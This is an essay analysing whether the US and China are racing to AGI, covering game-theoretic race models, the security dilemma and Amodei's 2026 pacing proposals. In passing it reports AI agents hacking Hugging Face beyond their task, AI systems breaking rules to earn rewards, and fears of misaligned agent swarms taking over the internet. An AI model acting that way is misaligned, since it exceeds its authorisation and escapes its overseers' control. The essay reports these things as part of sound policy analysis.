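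The sceptics are fewer than the number of their publications suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction* and co-wrote both the Wire China article and the study behind Transformer's history of the race narrative. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also doubt that a race to AGI is under way, but their later paper with Rendall relies on Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion. Sheehan, Chan and Ng add expertise on China from three other organisations. The H200 episode came after the 2025 publications, so it was something of a test of the sceptics' view, and the outcome supported it.

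### "General-purpose" intelligence

Translators usually render the Chinese term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) as AGI. *Tongyong* means "general-purpose" or "in common use", so Transformer suggests "general-purpose artificial intelligence" as a more direct translation. A model that can translate, write code and summarise contracts is arguably general-purpose already, even if it can't match people at most intellectual work.

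The Five-Year Plan's promise to explore general AI could refer to human-level AI or to better versions of today's models. Americans who read "AGI" in a translation may see a bid for global dominance where the author meant useful office software, but if they always assume the modest meaning, they could miss a real change in Chinese officials' aims.

China's economic planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, general-purpose technologies that Jeffrey Ding found took decades to spread. A manager at the Chinese AI company MiniMax told ECNS that AI would become "like water, electricity or coal". If AI spreads as electricity did, a country would not win the race by inventing it a few months before its rivals.

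*Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) traces this outlook to Deng Xiaoping, who came to power in 1978 and treated science and technology as the force that would modernise farming, industry and defence. For most Chinese citizens, technical progress has since meant better housing, trains and jobs. Nicholas Bequelin, who also co-wrote the Project Syndicate column on American AI companies, thinks talk of a race hides how much this outlook differs from American attitudes to AI. His history also shows that development and rivalry can go together. Mao promised in 1957 to overtake Britain and catch up with the United States, and Deng's programme helped build a formidable army.

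Some Chinese scientists do mean human-level AI when they use the term AGI, but they expect to reach it by another route. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever-larger language models will get there. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think real AGI has to act in the physical world. If they are right, some of China's spending on robots is also spending on AGI, which comparisons of data centres would miss. InfoCom reports an estimate that 90% of the 16,000 humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025 came from China. Most of the manufacturers are aiming at routine tasks, so for now these sales are better evidence of an industrial policy than of a race to superintelligence.

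### Who in China is racing?

The chief executives of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to achieve AGI. Alibaba's Eddie Wu has called it the company's primary objective. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba and Meta among the established companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence.

Companies run the American race too. OpenAI and Anthropic chose AGI as a goal without an order from Washington, and they pay for most of their own chips. If the lack of a Manhattan Project shows that China isn't racing, it shows much the same about the United States. Officials in Washington disagree about AGI as well. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Rendall and colleagues take the decision to allow H200 sales to China as a sign that the US government hasn't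 consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

Several Chinese companies are also trying to build AGI, so Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke left out too much when they concluded that American companies were racing one another. The Chinese companies have fewer chips, and their government mostly wants something other than AGI from them. When Xi Jinping visited a centre for AI start-ups in Shanghai in April 2025, he encouraged developers to align their ambitions with China's modernisation, according to ECNS.

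Supporters of the competition argument also cite China's 2017 AI plan, which does seek leadership in AI by 2030. The press often describes the new Five-Year Plan as a continuation of it. But the 2017 plan measured success partly by the size of the industry, and the industry ministry expected core AI businesses to have passed 1.2 trillion yuan (about $173 billion) in 2025. If the ministry and the plan count the same things, China beat its 2030 target for industry size five years early without building AGI.

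Eight Chinese government departments issued a similar plan in January 2026. According to The News' *China plans secure core AI technologies and industrial dominance by 2027*, it aims for a secure domestic supply of core AI technology by 2027, two or three world-leading companies, and more exports of Chinese AI. American companies have good reason to worry about that, but industrial planners in most large countries also want world-leading companies and a secure supply chain.

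Other evidence could fit either view. Amadori and colleagues cite reports that Beijing has told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, and that the Bank of China has pledged 1 trillion yuan in support for the AI industry. The travel advice could mean that Beijing regards AI researchers as it once regarded nuclear scientists, or that it fears the United States might detain them or competitors might hire them. The bank's money could help a lab build AGI or pay for factory robots.

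Chinese interest in superintelligence has become harder to dismiss since late 2025. That October, NBC News published a report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence", which Rendall and colleagues cite as a contrast to their own view. The line on general AI in the Five-Year Plan followed five months later. Chinese officials may be taking the idea more seriously as AI improves, just as American officials did after ChatGPT. But there is no public evidence yet that the government has committed chips or money on the scale a sprint to AGI would need.

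### An army that wants AI

China's military ambitions are much clearer. The People's Liberation Army describes future war as "intelligentized", meaning that AI will help with tasks such as finding targets, directing drones and making decisions. China's 2019 defence white paper said this kind of war was "on the horizon", and the 2017 AI plan called for closer ties between military and civilian research. The United States has similar aims, as the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Palantir and Scale AI show.

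An army can do much of this without AGI. A drone that has to find a tank when the enemy jams its radio link needs a small, reliable model on its own chip, because it can't reach a more capable one in a data centre. The Pentagon may reasonably want to limit Chinese military AI even if Beijing has no interest in superintelligence. To do that, it needs to know how well Chinese forces use AI, and Ding's research suggests that they have trouble sharing technology with civilian companies.

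The military race could become part of the AGI race if general models turned out to be much better at planning campaigns or designing weapons. Chinese and American generals would then both want the best model available. The army's programme is therefore a plausible reason for Beijing to join the AGI race later, but it isn't evidence that Beijing has already joined.

### What a gap of months can show

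Researchers usually measure the gap between the two countries by counting how long a Chinese model takes to match the best American model's score on a test. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, calculated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Jake Sullivan put the gap at about six months in October, and Asia Society put it at two or three.

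The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. A Chinese model may match an American one at school mathematics but fall well behind on long programming tasks. Release dates also matter. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners at first, so a comparison of models on general sale would have missed it and understated the American lead. The gap is probably between a few months and most of a year, and Chinese companies have kept it in that range despite having far less compute.

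The gap could be this small even if China weren't racing. A company that wants to sell programming assistants has to stay near the frontier or lose its customers, even if its managers never think about superintelligence. Chinese labs can also learn from published research and from the outputs of American models, which makes following cheaper than leading. The small gap shows that Chinese developers are capable and that knowledge spreads quickly, but not what they or their government would do with a lead.

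A large gap wouldn't prove a lack of interest either. If export controls had worked better and Chinese models were two years behind, Beijing might still be trying desperately to catch up. The share of its compute and money that it devotes to the frontier is a better guide to its intentions than how far behind its companies are.

### If the gap is small, do intentions matter?

Supporters of the competition argument can accept all this and reply that it makes little difference, because a government can change its policy faster than its rivals can respond. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the CCP would eventually "wake up to AGI". If it did so when Chinese companies were six months behind American ones, it could pool their chips and order them to work together, and Washington might have little warning. Military planners often prepare for what a rival could do because its weapons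 are easier to assess than its leaders' intentions.

This is a strong reason to keep watching China and to guard model weights against theft, but a weaker reason to build AI as fast as possible. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a commentary arguing that Chinese labs are probably well placed to follow soon after an American company builds superintelligence. Unless the advantage were decisive at once, the United States might lose its monopoly, as it lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb after four years. If the gap is small enough for China to overtake America, America could also struggle to turn its own lead into lasting dominance. This objection would not apply if self-improving AI were decisive within weeks, but that is the most speculative part of the dominance doctrine.

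Many people who want to race also make an assumption about China's intentions without noticing it. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* describes the common argument that China would race whatever the United States did, so Washington may as well race too and skip diplomacy. That argument needs evidence that Beijing wants AGI badly enough to ignore American restraint, which the size of the gap can't provide. The H200 episode suggests that in 2026 Beijing didn't want AGI badly enough even to import the chips.

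China's intentions matter most for whether American restraint could work. Suppose American labs stopped training more powerful models for a year while they improved their safety methods. Chinese labs six months behind would catch up about halfway through, and would then have to advance on their own with perhaps a tenth of the American labs' compute. A government bent on dominance would gather every chip in the country and press on, which would make the American pause reckless. A government that mainly wanted productive factories would have less reason to press on, because it could spend years putting existing models to work, so the pause might be fairly safe.

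Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke believe China is closer to the second case. They point to a 2024 Party resolution that proposed an "AI security oversight system", and to the 2025 founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Tsinghua University's CISS argues in *Beyond the AI race* that China wants to broaden access to AI and doesn't see AI solely as a race for supremacy. Chinese institutions have an obvious interest in saying so, and offering wide access is also a good way to win customers. Beijing's decision to turn away chips is better evidence than any of these statements.

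Even so, a government with no interest in winning the AGI race may still refuse to limit its AI. A treaty on dangerous AI would often cover the models that run factories and write software, so limits on frontier models could eventually hinder China's adoption targets. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares the United States to a sprinter and China to a marathon runner, and he doesn't expect Beijing to slow down just because Americans fear what their own labs might build.

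Beijing's intentions could also change, and some of the signs would be visible from outside. The sceptics' case would be much weaker if the government began to gather chips from private companies into one project, let in every foreign chip it could get, or stopped its leading labs from publishing their models' weights. A few more speeches about superintelligence would be less convincing evidence of a change.

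## Does the framing make a dangerous race more likely?

If Beijing isn't racing to build AGI, American talk of a race could give it a reason to start. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh considered the risks of race talk as well as those of an actual race. The distinction matters because officials can act on a story whether or not it is true. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that the "AI arms race" narrative reflects a mistaken view of AI's risks and adds significant new ones. CNAS has also warned about the spread of Chinese surveillance technology, so this worry isn't limited to people who view Beijing favorably. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that a group of British experts, in essays for a Cambridge University project, argued that the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

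These critics hold that a race would be dangerous and that the framing makes one more likely or more reckless. Researchers have worked out the first claim formally, but the second rests mostly on argument.

### A model of the race

Critics of racing often cite *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

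A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much worse the team thinks a rival's success is than its own. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. The trailing team can overtake by setting its safety slightly more than Δ below the leader's.

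If the lead is 0.2, the enmity is 0.4 and the leader sets its safety at 0.8, the rival can draw level by dropping its own safety to 0.6. Winning at that level is worth 0.6 to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth 0.8 × (1 − 0.4), or 0.48, so the rival cuts its safety. The leader then has to cut too. Once the leader is down to 0.5, the rival would have to drop to 0.3 to draw level. Winning would then be worth 0.3, the same as letting the leader win, so the rival no longer gains by undercutting and the cuts stop.

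The trailing team cuts its safety to win whenever *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* > Δ/*e*. The highest safety level the leader can keep without prompting that cut is therefore Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1. The table gives this maximum for several leads and degrees of enmity.

| Lead (Δ) | *e* = 0.25 | *e* = 0.4 | *e* = 0.8 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
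| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

With a lead of 0.2, the chance of a disaster is 20% if enmity is 0.25 and 80% if enmity is 1.

Suppose the leading country tightens its export controls. Its lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3, but the rival sees the controls as an attempt to hold it down for good, and enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.375, even though the policy achieved its aim. If enmity had stayed at 0.4, safety would have risen to 0.75. A policy like this makes a disaster less likely only if it raises the lead by a larger proportion than it raises enmity. In this example, safety would have stayed at 0.5 if enmity had risen to 0.6.

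### Leads buy safety, hostility spends it

In this formula, Anthropic's claim that a close race is bad for safety is about Δ, and the critics' claim that hostility is bad for safety is about *e*. Both claims can be right, so the dispute is about how much a given policy changes each number, and from what starting value.

Raising enmity reduces safety more when enmity starts low. With a lead of 0.2, raising enmity from 0.25 to 0.5 halves safety, from 0.8 to 0.4, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 only lowers safety from 0.22 to 0.2. Someone who thinks the CCP already regards an American victory as the end of its rule will therefore expect tough talk to do little further harm, and will want the largest possible lead. Tough talk would do much more harm if Beijing mainly wants productive factories, and the evidence on China's aims fits that view better for now, at least on AGI.

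The trailing side decides whether to undercut the leader, so the trailing side's enmity limits the leader. While the United States leads, how Beijing imagines an American victory therefore matters most. A slogan for American voters matters only if Chinese officials believe it. A published plan such as Amodei's entente strategy, which would use military superiority until rivals give up competing, probably matters more. His offer to share the benefits of AI would lower enmity only if Beijing trusted it.

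The framing can also change what people believe about the lead. If an American lab wrongly thinks that China is about to overtake it, it will behave as though Δ were close to zero and cut precautions that it had time to take.

Trying to build a lead may also reduce safety at first, because a government can anger its rival on the day it announces a policy, but the policy may take years to widen the lead. In the example above, safety would drop to 0.25 when enmity had risen to 0.8 and the lead was still 0.2. It would return to its original 0.5 only once the lead reached 0.4.

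The formula measures a lead by how much safety the trailing team would have to give up to catch up, rather than in months. A lead of 0.2 means giving up a fifth of full safety. Jake Sullivan estimates the American lead at six months. If dropping every precaution would save a lab 30 months, that is a lead of 0.2. If it would save only six, the lead is 1, and the leader can take every precaution without falling behind, however hostile its rival is. The danger therefore depends on how much time developers save by skipping precautions, which is also the figure missing from the companies' case against regulation. The less time safety rules add to development, the weaker both that case and the fear of a race to the bottom.

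A lead over China may also be the wrong lead to measure. In the model, Δ is the gap between the first and second teams, whatever their nationality. A leading American lab's closest competitor is usually another American lab, so export controls can leave Δ unchanged. The country's lead then improves safety only if American labs agree to use the extra time for safety, or if the government makes them. Enmity between two American companies is presumably lower than between Washington and Beijing, which reduces the risk, but the companies still have strong commercial reasons to want to be first.

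### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that the danger increases the more the teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. Their detailed results are more mixed. They compare teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The answer depends partly on μ (mu), which measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is 2, the strongest possible team is ahead of the weakest by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of a disaster:

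| | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own, because knowing that it is weak or that a rival is close behind tempts a team to take risks. But when enmity is fairly low and capability matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

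This is a poor argument for secrecy between countries. The United States and China already know roughly how their public models compare, so complete ignorance isn't possible. The model also covers only information about capabilities, whereas knowing that a rival has agreed to hold back, and being able to check, might lower enmity. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

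Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. With μ and *e* both at 0.5 and every team's capability known, going from two teams to five raises the chance of a disaster from 67% to 83%. This conflicts with the case for spreading AI among several companies to prevent a coup, because the rivalry that keeps any one company from dominating also encourages all of them to hurry.

Armstrong and colleagues chose a simple model to show the direction of each factor's effect, so these percentages are not forecasts. They list refinements they left out, such as varying levels of enmity between teams, and uncertainty about capability and safety. They also model only the final balance between the teams, not how a race unfolds. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents a later model that includes time, and finds that the outcome depends crucially on how soon a team can achieve supremacy. If that is right,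 claims that the contest will be over by 2028 are also part of the framing, and people who believe them may behave differently from people who expect the contest to last decades.

The model also treats safety only as something that slows development. In practice, careful work can make a product more reliable, and a new safety method that takes little effort would let both sides be safer without slowing down. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence, so each has reason to share such methods. They cite the Cold War precedent of the United States giving the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

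Finally, the trailing team can only race or lose. Real governments can also steal the leader's work, attack its data centres or negotiate.

### The security dilemma

The model takes enmity as given. The security dilemma, an old idea in international relations, helps explain where some of it comes from. One state takes a step it considers defensive, another sees a threat and responds, and the first treats the response as proof that it was right to worry. Both can end up less safe even if neither wanted to attack.

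Chip controls could easily work this way. An American official who blocks a sale may only want to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons. A Chinese planner sees a rival trying to hold back China's whole economy and spends more on domestic chips. The American then cites that spending as evidence that China is racing.

AI makes such misunderstandings especially likely. The same data centre can run a customer service chatbot or plan a cyberattack, and nobody can tell which from a satellite photograph. Rendall and colleagues add that governments can count planes and missiles much more easily than they can measure AI, and that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore look at the same models and reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead. Each might think it would win a war, or that it was about to fall fatally behind.

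The security dilemma explains a rivalry only if both sides mainly want security. If the CCP wants "run-the-table dominance", as Anthropic told the Senate, American restraint would not reassure Beijing and would only give China time. But the race framing makes it harder to find out whether China mainly wants security or dominance, because it leads people to see chip purchases, new data centres and even plans for factory software as moves in one contest.

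### A race with no winner

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark argued that a race to AGI would be a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either reaches AGI. In an ordinary arms race, by contrast, the winner is better off than the loser. He reasoned that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. Most safety work, he wrote, trains models not to say bad things rather than not to want bad things. The first AGI would probably also combine a language model with memory, software tools and other components, and he thinks research on controlling such hybrids has barely begun.

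Tegmark in effect rejects the race model's assumption, made by Armstrong and colleagues, that any team can achieve total safety by going slowly enough. If nobody knows how to control AGI, a lead of a year or two might add little safety however the leader used it. Readers who think the problem is hard but solvable with another year's work should therefore care a lot about leads, while those who think it needs decades should care mainly about whether anyone builds AGI at all.

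Researchers disagree widely about the risk from AI that seeks power against its makers' wishes. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. They also cite a survey from the same year in which 40% of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043. They point to more direct evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to earn rewards, including reports on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. That incident shows that developers can temporarily lose control of today's systems, but not how hard it would be to control much more capable ones.

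Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race: losing to a rival, starting a war and, worst of all, losing control of AI. They expect a race to leave less time for safety research, take people and money away from it, and encourage secrecy that prevents public debate. Even cautious developers would disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious could decide the outcome for everyone.

Some people might accept that danger knowingly. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid falling behind, and call such a contest "global Russian roulette". In the race model, a side doesn't have to be extremely hostile to take that risk. If it expects its rival to succeed safely, it will accept a risk of disaster as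 high as its enmity, *e*, to win instead, so an enmity of just over 0.1 is enough for a double-digit risk. Taken literally, the slogan describes an enmity above 1, where a side would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues excluded such values from their analysis.

Tegmark's alternative is to build only controllable "tool AI", with each country setting national safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until a developer could quantify its risk, as regulators already require for jet engines and nuclear reactors. He thinks China and the United States would each adopt such standards out of self-interest. That would remove much of the pressure to race, but tool AI is harder to separate from work toward AGI than the name suggests. An excellent programming assistant is a useful tool, and it is also what a lab trying to build AGI would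 want. Tegmark does say that for potentially uncontrollable AGI the standards should cover development as well as release.

### War before the finish line

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) test whether racing follows from the assumptions behind it. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They identify three dangers: war between great powers, loss of control, and a concentration of power that could end democracy in the winning country.

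The danger of war follows from the first assumption. If superintelligence could cancel out a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have to treat any project to build it as a threat to its survival and act before the project was finished. A limited attack with cyber or conventional weapons might look less risky than doing nothing. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei's talk of "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991" gives Beijing and Moscow clear reason to worry.

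They see three ways for the United States to avoid this, all unattractive. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. Washington might try to hide the project, but the huge data centres and electricity use would be hard to conceal. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but that would require a close race, which would leave no spare time for safety. China might also steal the research, which would erase the American lead. If it can't, it has more reason to attack.

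The second danger also follows from the case for racing. A country gains a decisive advantage only if its AI improves too quickly for others to catch up, but such rapid improvement also leaves the least time to work out how to control the AI. Slower progress makes control easier, but it also lets rivals keep pace, so winning matters less.

This is an effective argument against racing for superintelligence, but it doesn't apply to everyone who wants an American lead. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the ordinary aim of staying ahead in technology. An official can want American chips in Brazilian data centres, or better drones than China's, without believing in a decisive advantage, and these policies are much less likely to provoke an attack.

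Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to a preventive attack. They think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and they themselves find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war to stop another from doing something that looks harmless. They expect the risk to rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly improving itself, and worry that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. They also describe dangers that don't require a deliberate attack. Military AI could leave leaders less time to think, and a weaker state that feared a first strike might let a machine decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent.

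*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that this fear could be a source of stability, because governments have little reason to bid for AI dominance if they expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. The proposal is striking because Schmidt had chaired the commission that told Congress the United States had to win, and Wang had bought the advertisement about winning the "AI War" earlier the same year.

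Deterrence by sabotage works only if each side can see what the other is building, recognise a bid for dominance, and do enough damage to stop it without starting a larger war. It isn't clear that any of these conditions holds. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough, and they cite critics including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote the article "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". The United States would also struggle to rely on such deterrence while seeking a large and growing lead, because a nervous rival would want to sabotage that lead.

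### Prisoners or partners?

People who consider a race inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Both therefore race, though both would prefer that neither did. *Against racing to AGI* presents this case for racing and then disputes it, arguing in part that racing makes the other side more likely to race.

Katzke and Futerman think a trust dilemma is a better description. They take the idea from political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 article on the security dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side wants to race only if it expects the other to. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their table swaps these last two payoffs, but the intended order is clear from their text.

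With these numbers, a government that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* expects a payoff of 10*p* from restraint and 1 + *p* from racing. It should hold back if *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11%. That supports the claim that imperfect trust would be enough.

But the threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. Suppose racing alone is worth 8, because the winner would probably keep control of its AI and dominate its rival, and holding back alone is worth −10. The game is still a trust dilemma, since both sides do best if both hold back, but each now needs to be about 85% sure that the other will hold back. A government that fears an enemy's victory above all will see the game this way, and the competition argument encourages that fear. The framing can therefore prevent cooperation even if both sides still prefer it.

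One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples supports the same point. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control, it will race, even though it is 80% sure that China would hold back. It would have to be over 90% sure to hold back itself. Katzke and Futerman reply that racing also risks war and the collapse of democracy at home. If those brought the total risk to 50%, the United States would only have to be just over 50% sure that China would hold back.

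In this example, as in the race model, the best choice depends heavily on how bad the rival's victory looks. If the United States thought Chinese dominance was half as bad as losing control, and expected China to keep control of its AI, the two options would be equally good. Describing a Chinese lead as a catastrophe can therefore affect the decision, because believing it changes which policy is rational.

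In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue that self-interest might move countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Leonard Dung contributed to this paper, to *Against racing to AGI* and to the paper with Rendall, so the agreement between the three papers doesn't amount to separate confirmations, though it does show that the position is coherent.

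### Would the rivalry exist anyway?

One reply to the critics is that the United States and China would compete however the competition was described. China's government called AI a focus of international competition in 2017, well before Altman's op-ed. Chinese officials can also see which chips Washington blocks and how many data centres American companies build, and they probably learn more from these actions than from speeches. If so, more polite language would change very little.

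That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the word "race" is the main problem, but the framing also affects policy arguments, as the campaigns against state AI laws showed. Two countries can compete for chip sales and military advantage and still agree that neither should release an AI it can't control. They are less likely to agree if both believe that the winner of the race gets everything.

The evidence so far goes against the strongest version of the self-fulfilling prophecy. In 2024 Tegmark wrote that the West pursuing the entente strategy "virtually guarantees" that China will too. Since then, Trump has made dominance in AI an official goal and American companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, but there is still no public sign of a Chinese state project to build AGI. Beijing also turned away most of the H200 chips, which a country provoked into racing would be unlikely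 to do.

The prophecy could still come true later. Rendall and colleagues say only that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, which is easier to defend than Tegmark's near-certainty. If China did race, the United States might lose its lead. If fear of an American victory led Beijing to pool its companies' chips and import as many foreign chips as it could, American policy would have both raised enmity and reduced Δ.

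A better reply for supporters of the competition argument is that a clear lead makes a race less dangerous. In the model, once the lead is as large as the rival's enmity, the leader can take every precaution and the rival gains nothing by rushing. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the same case when he wrote that a "healthy lead" would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right.

Rendall and colleagues object that his plan depends on China not attacking first, and on Beijing then either accepting American terms or losing power without unacceptable harm to the United States. They also doubt that the leader would use its lead to improve safety, since the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want. The formula doesn't guarantee this either, because Δ/*e* is the most safety available to the leader, and a leader that cares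 more about profit or its next election can choose less. Anyone who defends a lead as a way to improve safety should therefore want a rule, adopted in advance, about how the leader will use it.

Others think speed itself might help. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects essays on whether the greater danger lies in the race or in the ambiguous period before AGI, when governments can't tell how powerful AI is about to become. In one of them, "Racing toward clarity," Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between states more stable. If uncertainty is the main cause of war, getting through that period quickly has some appeal. But it would also leave less time to solve the control problem, and AGI might not make the balance of power any clearer.

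### Measuring the effect of the framing

Some of this should be measurable. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to radically transformative AI in which the players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This supports the fear of preventive attack, though players don't suffer the consequences of the wars they start, and the designers decide how much winning is worth. The game also tests how people behave in a race, not how the framing affects them. To test that, the organisers would have to run the same game with two groups, tell only one that whoever wins AI wins everything, and compare how often each group attacked, skipped safety tests or made a deal.

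A survey could do something similar at much lower cost. Researchers could describe a proposed law that delays new models by a month for testing, mention competition with China to a random half of the respondents, and ask everyone whether they support the law. A second version could mention the shared danger of losing control. Neither Katzke and Futerman nor Rendall and colleagues present such an experiment, although their warnings about the framing depend on what it would find. The public doesn't set AI policy, so the most useful participants would be congressional staff, military officers and people who work at AI labs. It would still be hardest to measure how much American talk of victory changes what officials in Beijing expect to lose, which matters most in the race model.

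## Can the United States slow down without losing, alone or with China?

Supporters of the competition argument often say that a lead would give the United States time to make AI safe. In 2026 some of the people who most wanted that lead proposed using part of it this way. Dario Amodei, who had urged democracies for two years to stay ahead of China, made the most detailed proposal. By September he wanted democracies' AI companies to slow down.

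### From testing to pacing

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified third parties would test any model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Before this proposal, Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. Amodei said that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so stricter rules might have missed them.

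He kept his plan for a coalition of democracies but made it harder to join than in his 2025 op-ed with Matt Pottinger. An absolute monarchy would struggle to qualify, because members would now have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he wanted in the United States, such as oversight of autonomous weapons by courts or legislatures.

The June essay didn't ask anyone to develop AI more slowly, but that same month Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic called for a way for leading developers and governments to slow or pause frontier AI together (Quartz, 2026). In July, 1,224 employees of frontier labs asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted their letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the signatories wanted to prepare for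 a slowdown, not start one immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, which had nothing to do with their task. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

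He still thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense. Models were then so weak that using them to study alignment would have been like learning about human psychology from bacteria. By 2026 researchers had much more to study. If a slowdown bought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and developers used it for alignment, he thought they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposed three steps:

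- Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether it follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Democratic coordination: companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law, so Amodei wanted a legal waiver.
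- Global coordination: democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, Amodei described four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Companies could keep training models under Amodei's pacing proposal, and TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reported that he considered a global pause unlikely. He argued that democracies acting on their own could give up only as much time as their lead over Chinese projects, a condition that Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls the "China clause". Amodei therefore wanted to keep the lead as large as possible. He supported restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic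 co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

This differs from his entente strategy of 2024, in which rivals would eventually give up competing and accept the coalition's offer. He now wanted to negotiate with Beijing while the competition continued. He also now wanted the lead mainly to give time for safety work, rather than for military superiority, although he still worried that China could dominate democracies militarily if it got ahead.

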